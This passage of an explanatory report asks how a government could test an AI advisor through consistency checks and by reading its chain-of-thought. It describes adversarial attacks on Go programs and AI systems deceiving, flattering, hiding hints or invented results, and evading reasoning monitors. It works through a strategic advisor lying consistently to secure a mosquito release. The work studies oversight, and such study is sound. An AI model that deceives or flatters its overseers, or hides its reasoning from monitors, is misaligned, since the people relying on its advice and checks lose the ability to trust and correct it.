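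More search doesn't always help in these positions. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists some in which KataGo missed the correct move even after a billion steps of search. Martin and colleagues saw contradictions disappear with deeper search, but in ordinary chess positions that nobody had selected to make the program fail. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), which uses such a program as a standard of good play, lists the weakness among the limitations of its method.

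The attackers in Go were trained on who won each game. An attacker against a malaria advisor can't be trained that way, but it can be guided by contradictions instead, as the genetic algorithm was. The government's staff could have a program write thousands of variations on the mosquito question and keep refining the ones that bring the advisor closest to contradicting itself.

### Bail decisions

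Fluri and colleagues also applied their method to forecasts and to bail decisions, which people often disagree about. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, the details of 1,560 real defendants and asked whether each should be released on bail. For each defendant, they made five versions with a worse criminal record and five with a better one. The rule was that a worse record must never improve a defendant's chances of release.

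The model broke this rule for 78 defendants, or 5%. Most involved an answer of "undecided". For three defendants, the model switched from refusing bail to granting it when the record got worse, and for seven it switched from granting bail to refusing it when the record got better. These ten reversals affected only about 0.6% of defendants, but a judge would find any of them hard to defend.

Earlier studies with the same data had asked whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues preferred to ask about bail because a longer record might, in some unusual cases, go with a lower chance of reoffending, so a contradiction would not have proved an error. Rules about ecology need the same care. An ecologist should confirm that releasing more mosquitoes could never make a gene drive less effective, however obvious that seems, before anyone treats a violation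 as an error.

Fluri and colleagues think the model did fairly well on bail because each case had only a few facts, so the model could apply a simple rule. A simple rule produces few contradictions even if it is a bad one. For example, a model that refused bail to everybody would produce none.

### Errors that leave no contradiction

A program can also be badly wrong in the same way every time. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Black can force checkmate. After searching 60 million nodes, Leela had not found the checkmate and gave Black's best move a 5.9% chance of winning. If Leela missed the same checkmate with the colours swapped, the two evaluations would agree and the test would not detect the error.

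The chess results therefore give the number of contradictions but not the share of wrong evaluations that the tests miss, which is needed to calculate how much a pass is worth. That share could be measured in games for which perfect play is known. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained small programs to play Connect Four by a method similar to Leela's and compared their moves with those of a perfect solver. The standard version chose a best move 78.5% of the time and made at least one mistake in each of 60 games. Connect Four has a mirror symmetry, so a tester could count how many of these known mistakes a mirror test exposes, which would be the kind of positive control that Kaur recommends. Tables of perfect play also exist for chess positions with up to seven pieces, one fewer than in the artificial positions used to test Leela.

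Some evidence from language models suggests that consistency goes with accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on evaluating chess positions, with Stockfish as the standard of accuracy. All six did very badly on rotated boards. Even the best model's evaluations of a position and its rotated version were within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of pairs, and the models often declared legal positions illegal. On four other tests, the more consistent models were also more accurate, except that the top two swapped places. This comparison covers only six models, all weak at the task and since superseded. It suggests that consistency can help in choosing between advisors, but it is weaker evidence that a particular consistent answer is right.

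None of the chess programs was trying to pass a test, so their failure rates describe mistaken advisors, not strategic ones. Fluri and colleagues assume that lying consistently is harder than honestly reporting one's beliefs, but their experiments don't test this. A strategic advisor could make consistent lying easier by lying about a single fact. Suppose it understates how far the mosquitoes fly and reasons correctly from that figure. Its answers about which villages to warn, which neighbouring countries to consult and how much monitoring will cost would then agree.

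## Forecasts tested against the laws of probability

AI systems that forecast world events have recently caught up with the best humans, though they are not far ahead of them as Leela is. Suppose the government asks one of these systems how likely malaria deaths are to halve by 2045 if the mosquito release goes ahead. If an expert human forecaster gives a different number, there is no longer much reason to prefer the human's, and nobody will know the outcome for nearly two decades. But the government can ask the system for hundreds of related forecasts today and test whether the probabilities are consistent with each other.

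### How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one, does the same for the leading bots, and scores the two teams against each other. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by an average of 20 points per question. In spring 2026, they won by 1.25 points over 99 questions, though the margin of error included a win for the bots. Wilson (2026) reports a latest gap of 0.26 points in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In the summer, the best professionals were still ahead, but they held only the top four places on the leaderboard.

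ForecastBench, another benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts all date from 2024. The institute concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

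The price on a prediction market, where traders stake money on the outcome, is a stricter standard. Dominus (2026) calculated in a forum post that 442 of ForecastBench's forecasters had done worse than the market price that came with each question, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, also gave models current prices, as well as news, for 1,367 events, most of them in sport. The best model, GPT-5, was about as accurate as the market. Its probabilities were better calibrated than the market's, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. But betting on its forecasts would have returned 94 cents per dollar.

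De Neufville (2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*), a former sceptic, now thinks AI forecasters are close to top human performance. It is fair to call the two roughly equal, but forecasting contests can only score questions that resolve soon, such as one in Metaculus's spring tournament about how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter.

### Rules that related forecasts must obey

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied the method that Fluri and colleagues had used on Leela to forecasts of yes-or-no events, with ten rules that all follow from the laws of probability. These are the main ones, with invented forecasts that would break them:

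| Rule | What must hold | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of P and of not-P add up to 1 | 60% that malaria deaths will halve, 50% that they won't |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same answer | 60% for "fall by at least half", 70% for "fall by 50% or more" |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, then P is no likelier than Q | 30% that deaths will halve, 40% that they will fall by three quarters |
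| Conjunction | "P and Q" is no likelier than P or Q alone, and at least as likely as their sum minus 1 | 20% that the drive will spread to another species, 25% that it will do so and deaths will halve |
| Conditional probability | The chance of P, times the chance of Q given P, equals the chance of both | 50% that deaths will halve, 20% that the drive will spread if they do, 15% for both |
| Expected evidence | The chance of P is the average of its chances with and without Q, weighted by how likely Q is | 60% for success overall, but 50% if the pilot trial goes well and 40% if it goes badly |

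The other four rules deal with "or" statements and with chains of three events.

To apply the rules, Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o turn ordinary forecasting questions into related sets, then put each question to the forecaster separately. Another call to a language model rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relation, because a badly worded negation could otherwise make a consistent forecaster seem to contradict itself. In a later study, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues read 150 sets that an AI judge had approved and found no mistakes. By the formula for clean records, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of the sets that judge approves are faulty.

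The results depend heavily on whether the model has access to its earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of questions about future events. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the models gave contradictory answers in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When each set was asked in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave contradictory answers in three of the 30 sets and Gemma 4 in one. A model with access to its last answer can adjust the next one to fit, so passing the test within one conversation mostly shows that the model can apply the rules. This may be why Yang and colleagues found that most models were already reliably consistent, since their models forecast every outcome of an event from the same background material.

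### The profit a bettor can guarantee

To measure how badly a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other, Paleka and colleagues used an old argument about betting. Suppose a forecaster must buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to the probability it gives that event. In an example from Filbry and colleagues, the forecaster gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. A bettor can sell it both tickets for a total of $1.10 and pay out $1, keeping 10 cents whichever outcome happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

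If the prices never changed, the bettor could repeat this trade forever and make an unlimited profit from even the smallest contradiction. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of an event from a to p receives log p − log a if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) if it doesn't. (These are natural logarithms, and either amount can be negative.) The arbitrage score of a set of forecasts is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee.

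For negation, the score has a simple formula. Let a be the forecast that an event will happen and b the forecast that it won't. The bettor moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. The total profit from both trades is then

2 log p − log[a(1 − b)] if the event happens, and

2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)b] if it doesn't.

A higher p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest when they are equal. That happens when

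p ÷ (1 − p) = √[a(1 − b)] ÷ √[(1 − a)b]

and substituting this value of p into either line gives the arbitrage score:

V(a, b) = −2 log( √[a(1 − b)] + √[(1 − a)b] )

If the forecasts add up to 1, the two square roots are a and 1 − a, which sum to 1, so the score is 0.

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548. Their sum is 0.995, which gives a score of about 0.010. For forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, the square roots are √0.8811 = 0.939 and √0.0011 = 0.033, and the score is about 0.057. Each pair's total differs from 1 by 0.1, but the second pair scores more than five times as high. The higher score makes sense for anyone who has to plan for the event not happening. The first pair puts the chance of that at 50% and 60%, and the second at 11% and 1%. With the second pair, the cost of insuring against it would differ elevenfold depending on which forecast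 the insurer used.

The result depends on how the tester limits the bettor. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) keeps prices fixed but caps the bettor's total stakes at 1, which gives a guaranteed profit of 0.05 for both pairs. Both measures are valid, but the moving-price version suits decisions about rare disasters better because it is more sensitive to contradictions between probabilities near 0 or 1.

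Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation. A score of 0.01 is roughly the contradiction between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. Forecasts from OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models when they tested it, violated the negation rule in 58% of the pairs based on questions from forecasting websites, and the consequence rule in 27%.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

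The government has little use for consistent forecasts unless consistent forecasters also tend to be right. Paleka and colleagues tested this on questions with known outcomes, 242 from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 they generated from news articles. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation between arbitrage scores and Brier scores across forecasters. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

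| Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Of the rules in the table, conditional probability was the best guide to accuracy on both sets of questions, and a longer version with three events did almost as well (0.78 and 0.75). On the news questions, forecasters that obeyed the negation rule better were slightly less accurate, even though negation is the most obvious rule to test. This may be because hedging towards 50% makes the negation rule easy to satisfy and the conditional rule hard.

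These correlations come from only eight language models, which Paleka and colleagues ran with and without step-by-step reasoning. They excluded any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50%. With twelve forecasters, for example, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.60 runs from about 0.04 to 0.87, and a true correlation slightly above zero could easily produce −0.36. The correlation of 0.92 is less uncertain, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.98, although it is also the highest of ten. The results also depend on how inconsistency is measured. Under a second measure that Paleka and colleagues devised, the correlation for expected evidence on the website questions rises from 0.20 to 0.77.

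General ability could also explain part of the pattern, because better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. To gauge this, Paleka and colleagues correlated the same Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, an exam in academic subjects. The correlations were 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten rules combined. MMLU would therefore have been almost as good a guide for choosing between these forecasters as the full set of consistency tests, though clearly worse than the conditional rule. Paleka and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Raj and colleagues, who found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on questions about common misconceptions.

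It is still unknown whether the relationship holds for distant events. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 tests built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Anyone can score a model's consistency on them now and find out then whether the more consistent models were more accurate. That horizon is still short compared with the mosquito decision's. As with the chess results, a high correlation would help the government choose between advisors but would not show how much a single pass should increase its trust in one.

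### Training a forecaster to be consistent

If inconsistent forecasters tend to be less accurate, removing their contradictions might make them more accurate. One way to try this is to replace their forecasts with the prices at which the bettor stops, which are consistent. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 become about 0.45 and 0.55. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that puts related questions to GPT-4o mini, works out the bettor's prices and reports those. Its forecasts were more consistent than the model's original ones on the rules used for the correction, but not reliably on other rules, and they were not reliably more accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on the consistency score could learn to score well without forecasting any better.

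In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Since the second result implies the first, at least one number is wrong, and the smallest correction is to set both to 45%. If the right numbers are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it less accurate. Both pairs obey the laws of probability, so those laws alone don't determine which pair is right.

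Yuan and colleagues looked for the missing information in the forecaster's reasoning. For each question and a set of related ones, they had GPT-5.1 search the news, make a forecast and write down its reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen3.6, then read all the forecasts and reasoning in the set and revised the forecasts. They had trained Qwen3.6 on past questions, giving roughly equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. On 1,587 new questions, its revisions cut GPT-5.1's Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, or by 9.3%, and reduced violations of the laws of probability by 82 to 90%, depending on the rule.

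They compared it with several simpler methods. The last two columns cover sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and chains of events in which each implies the next:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Violations, exclusive outcomes | Violations, chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained supervisor | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs of GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest correction that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
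| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction improved accuracy the least, and one of them reduced it. Ranking these four systems by consistency alone would have put the two most accurate ones last.

Averaging ten runs involves no logical rules, yet it removed about half the contradictions and achieved 70% of the supervisor's gain in accuracy. Many of the contradictions were therefore probably random variation between runs, which averaging reduces. The rest of the supervisor's advantage seems to depend on the reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The supervisor was also trained on real outcomes, so its success isn't evidence that consistency alone produces accuracy.

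Training a model for accuracy seems to improve its consistency. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of events and found that its forecasts had fewer of the violations that Paleka and colleagues measure, even though they hadn't trained it for consistency. This is to be expected, because forecasts that match the true probabilities can't contradict each other.

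A supervisor like this also changes what a later consistency test can detect. If an advisor reconciles its forecasts before anyone sees them, the forecasts will mostly pass the test, and passing will be better evidence that the supervisor works than that the original forecasts were consistent. A government that wanted to use consistency as a check would need to see the forecasts before the supervisor revised them.

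### Forecasts that are consistent and wrong

A forecaster can pass most of the tests without knowing anything about the events, by giving every event a 50% chance. Paleka and colleagues mention that such a forecaster satisfies negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. It satisfies seven of the ten rules in all, including consequence and conjunction. It fails the conditional rule, which requires it to give two events together a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it gives them 0.5. The arbitrage score for that failure is about 0.07, seven times the threshold. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would need a consistent model of the world to satisfy many different rules. That is probably true of most forecasters, but that model could still be mistaken.

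Filbry and colleagues tested how models revise probabilities in the light of evidence. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the models all the numbers needed to calculate how likely each class was. In the harder version, the calculation required a computer simulation. Models that could not run one recognised that they needed it, but some reported invented results as though they had run it. Eight probabilities can add up to 1 even if nobody has run the simulation, so checking their total would not reveal the invention. Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities were far from the right ones until it was allowed to run code, and then they were nearly exact.

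The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts is safe from every Dutch book (a set of bets that makes money against the forecasts whatever happens) if and only if at least one probability distribution fits all of them. Andrews bases a test on this theorem. The test lists every possible combination of outcomes and uses a computer to search for bets that would make money in all of them. It can be run without knowing what actually happens. If the search finds no such bets, no further test of the same answers can show that they break the laws of probability. But the distribution that fits them could be any distribution at all, and Andrews stresses that coherence is not enough for good behaviour.

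A strategic advisor can take advantage of this. Suppose the government asks whether malaria cases will halve within ten years of the release and whether the gene drive will spread to another mosquito species. There are four possible outcomes. The advisor wants the release to go ahead, so it moves probability from the outcomes that might put the government off to the one that would please it most:

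| Outcome | Advisor's real estimate | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cases halve, no spread | 40% | 72% |
| Cases halve, spread | 10% | 8% |
| Cases don't halve, no spread | 30% | 14% |
| Cases don't halve, spread | 20% | 6% |

The reported numbers add up to 100%, so any answers the advisor calculates from them will agree. The advisor reports an 80% chance that cases will halve and a 20% chance that they won't. It puts the risk of spread at 10% if cases halve and 30% if they don't, which makes 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 14%, overall. That matches the total in the table, as the rule of expected evidence requires. The reported chance that cases halve and the drive spreads is 8%, which equals 0.8 × 0.10, as the conditional rule requires. The arbitrage score is 0 on all ten rules, as it would be for the real estimates. But the risk of spread is 30% in the real estimates. If the government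 would cancel the release at any risk above 20%, the false figure of 14% would lead it to go ahead with a release it would otherwise have cancelled.

The rules would expose an advisor that lied less consistently. Suppose it reported a 14% risk of spread but, in a separate conversation, gave its real estimate of 70% that the drive would not spread. Those two answers score 0.039, nearly four times the threshold. To avoid this, a strategic advisor has to use the same false distribution in every conversation. The models that Filbry and colleagues tested would have struggled to do so, since they contradicted themselves across conversations even with no reason to lie. Sharing notes between conversations would make consistent lying much easier.

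Checking forecasts against known outcomes would eventually reveal the bias, but slowly. If the advisor said 14% on many independent questions when the right figure was 30%, its Brier score would be worse than that of a forecaster who said 30% by about 0.026 on average. The difference would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after around 130 such questions. An honest advisor with a mistaken model of mosquito ecology could report the same numbers as the strategic one, and its error would be just as hard to detect.

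Consistency tests of recommendations have the same limitation. Andrews describes a test for choices within a budget, based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose an advisor recommends one mix of bed nets, vaccines and mosquito releases when the government could also have afforded a second mix. It should not recommend the second mix at other prices if the first would have cost less than the second. An advisor whose choices never conflict in this way, even through a chain of comparisons, chooses as if it were maximising a fixed objective. An advisor that always spent the whole budget on mosquito releases, whatever their price, would pass even if the releases saved no one.

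## Reading the reasoning a model gives for its answer

Consistency tests compare only an advisor's answers. Most current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text that researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The government could read this trace as an argument and judge whether its evidence and logic support the mosquito release. It could also read the trace as a report of how the advisor reached its recommendation, and look for signs of carelessness, flattery or deceit.

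A model's explanation can be a sound argument for its answer without being an accurate report of how the model reached it. When asked for 36 + 59, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the right answer, and if asked how it did the sum, it describes adding the digits and carrying the one. Researchers who examined its internal computations found that it had partly relied on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case of unfaithfulness, meaning that the stated reason doesn't report what produced the answer. The description is still a valid argument, since anyone who follows it can confirm that the sum is 95.

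Barez and colleagues require four things of a faithful explanation. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning, and the explanation must include every important cause. The reasoning must also be sound, though they accept that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that use reasoning traces, and found that 21.7% relied on the trace as an account of what the model was doing internally, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

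A reader can assess a model's reasoning as an argument even if it isn't how the model reached its answer, but the reader has to know the subject. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's claim that some code was open to attack because null characters hidden in a piece of text would make the program reserve too little memory. A jury of three AI models accepted the analysis, even though they had the reference answer. Human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. A minister who can't judge ecology is in a similar position to the jury. The minister may hope to learn more by reading the reasoning as a report of how the model reached its answer, since someone who doesn't know ecology can still recognise flattery.

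### Hints that change the answer

Researchers test whether a trace is faithful by planting a known influence on the answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a cue that points to one option, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that option. Then they count how many of the traces in those cases mention the cue.

In the original study, published in 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on a new question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and made a detailed case for the wrong answer. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the experiment as a test of the simple picture that the question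 produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer. That picture is incomplete if a cue changes the answer and the reasoning never mentions it.

Anthropic's 2025 study applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces. It used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces in that study mentioned the hint that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

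These rates determine how much a clean trace should raise confidence in the advice. Suppose only real influences appear in traces, and the government starts out 80% confident that nothing improper influenced the advisor. If real influences appear 25% of the time, then 75% of the influenced traces still look clean. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.75, or 1.33, so a clean trace raises the government's confidence only to 84%. If real influences appeared 90% of the time, the ratio would be 10 and confidence would rise to almost 98%.

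Some newer models come close to that. Young ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Admission rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depends on the kind of influence. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may leave out a helpful hint because using it seems unremarkable.

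### What the thinking text contains and the answer leaves out

The people who receive advice often see only the final answer and the explanation that comes with it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 models had followed a misleading hint:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
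| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint, although 93% of its thinking texts did. These figures probably make the answers look more evasive than they are. In most of the heavy-omission cases that Young read, the answer was just a letter, so it left out the hint but gave no other explanation in its place. The search terms also included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long thinking text than in a short answer.

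One of the less excusable answers was to a question about diabetic patients with catheters. The hint pointed to a wrong option, that mineral deposits are less likely to block their catheters. DeepSeek-R1's thinking text included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. The answer then gave an argument for the hinted option that appears nowhere in the thinking text: diabetics produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to form deposits. A patient could easily find this argument convincing.

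Li and colleagues distinguish between the raw trace, the summary that a developer may release in its place, and the explanation written for the user. A summary can remove hesitations and reversals from the reasoning and make it look more coherent than it was. The government should therefore find out which of these texts it is reading before drawing conclusions from what the text omits.

### Preferences that arrive through a tool

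In most hint experiments, the cue is in the user's message. An AI advisor to a ministry would also read emails and documents, and could learn from them what the minister wants to hear. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested this on 15 models with questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They put identical text revealing the user's political or ethical leanings in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. In some versions a summary stated those leanings, and in others the model had to infer them from raw material such as emails.

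All 15 models were less likely to say they had decided to tailor the answer when the preference came through a tool rather than in the user's message, and also when they had to infer it. The share of responses that followed the preference without saying so was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for messages. Instructing the models to attribute all information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

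Gema and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. Given one response that followed the preference and one that didn't, it rated the tailored one as more suspicious 71 to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the trace as well as the answer helped little, raising this rate by one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message and by no detectable amount when it came through a tool.

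### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Somebody has to decide whether a trace admits to the influence of a hint, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. A search for set phrases counted 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three AI judges for the traces that the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%. The difference between the last two methods varied with the type of hint:

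| Hint | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| A leaked answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading instructions | 80.6% | 77.7% |

With the expert's opinion, the search and panel counted 883 traces as faithful that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse was true of only two. Nearly all the traces mentioned the expert, but many then argued for the answer as if the expert had made no difference. The choice of classifier can even reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

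For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%, while Anthropic's study had reported 39%, with different prompts and a different version of the model. By the earlier arithmetic, the likelihood ratio of a clean trace from this model could be from about 1.6 to 19. The top of that range is too high, because a hint will also appear in the trace when the model considers it and rejects it. A government worried about flattery should use the stricter standard, because a trace can mention the minister's enthusiasm and then cover only mosquitoes, with no acknowledgment that the enthusiasm affected the advice.

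Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with a false one. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the traces that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful counted as faithful on other measures. Giving models a larger budget for reasoning raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can change the answer through the written reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. This is a good reason not to call every omission deceptive, but an omission still leaves readers unaware of a hint they needed to know about.

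### When a model has to write its steps down

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defended traces on different grounds in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), proposing to treat the trace as a scratchpad rather than a story about the model's reasoning. A model generates text in small pieces, and it can do only a limited amount of computation in sequence before each one. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The hints in Anthropic's tests were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything, so there was little reason for them to appear in the trace.

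METR therefore made the hints harder. It gave models mathematics problems they had failed to solve in ten attempts, each with one of 131 hints to the answer, some of which took several steps to work out. A model that then solved the problem had almost certainly used the hint. Among 21,272 reasoning traces involving hints that needed written steps, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the hint.

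This is a looser standard than the one in the hint experiments. In METR's illustration, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then asks what 16 plus 7 is. The dream is a lie, but the trace still shows the calculation. METR also had OpenAI's o3 read traces without seeing the clue and judge whether the model had used one. It correctly flagged 99.3% of the traces in which the model had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those in which it had not. o3 was therefore about 137 times as likely to clear a trace if the model had not used a clue than if it had (a likelihood ratio of 0.962/0.007).

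That figure is probably too high for ordinary use. METR had forcefully instructed the models to use the clues, which made some traces odd and easy to spot, and the honest traces came from easier problems. Specialists spent 119 hours looking for prompts that would make models hide their use of a clue, and the detector still caught the models. But METR notes that training might teach a model to hide its use of a clue even though prompting failed to.

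METR also found a weakness in Anthropic's early version of the hint test. Without any hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 52 of 198 science questions wrongly on the first attempt, then got 16 of those right on the second. If a hint had been present the second time, the test would have penalized the model for not mentioning a hint it hadn't used. Young's experiments are less prone to this problem because every hint pointed to a wrong answer.

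METR's result probably applies better to checking an advisor's calculations than to detecting its bias. Estimating how a gene drive would spread takes many steps, so the trace will probably show them. The advisor needs no such steps to lean towards the minister's view, and METR lists flattery among the influences that a trace may not reveal, along with bias about protected characteristics in job applications. The government might therefore see every line of the calculation and still not learn why the advisor chose an optimistic figure for how far mosquitoes fly.

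### Predicting the advisor from its explanations

If an explanation is faithful, it should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measure and applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. Five other models then predict what it will say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

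(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models' explanations contain information about their own decisions that an outsider can't work out from the answer.

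But 5 to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were exchanged, it chose to swerve. Many philosophers would accept the principle as an argument for the first choice, but it can't have determined that choice, because it applies equally to the second case.

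### What developers disclose

METR's defence of traces weakens as models learn to do more without writing it down. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that people or programs reading the model's traces are less able to detect what it is doing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the subject at length and includes an outside evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors, but most of its evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to do so. OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

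Monitoring models through their written reasoning will probably keep getting harder. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that OpenAI's models can reason better without written steps as they become better at predicting text, and that some kinds of training give them more control over what they write. The measures are imperfect, but the researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AISI, reports a similar decline in monitorability in tests of models before release.

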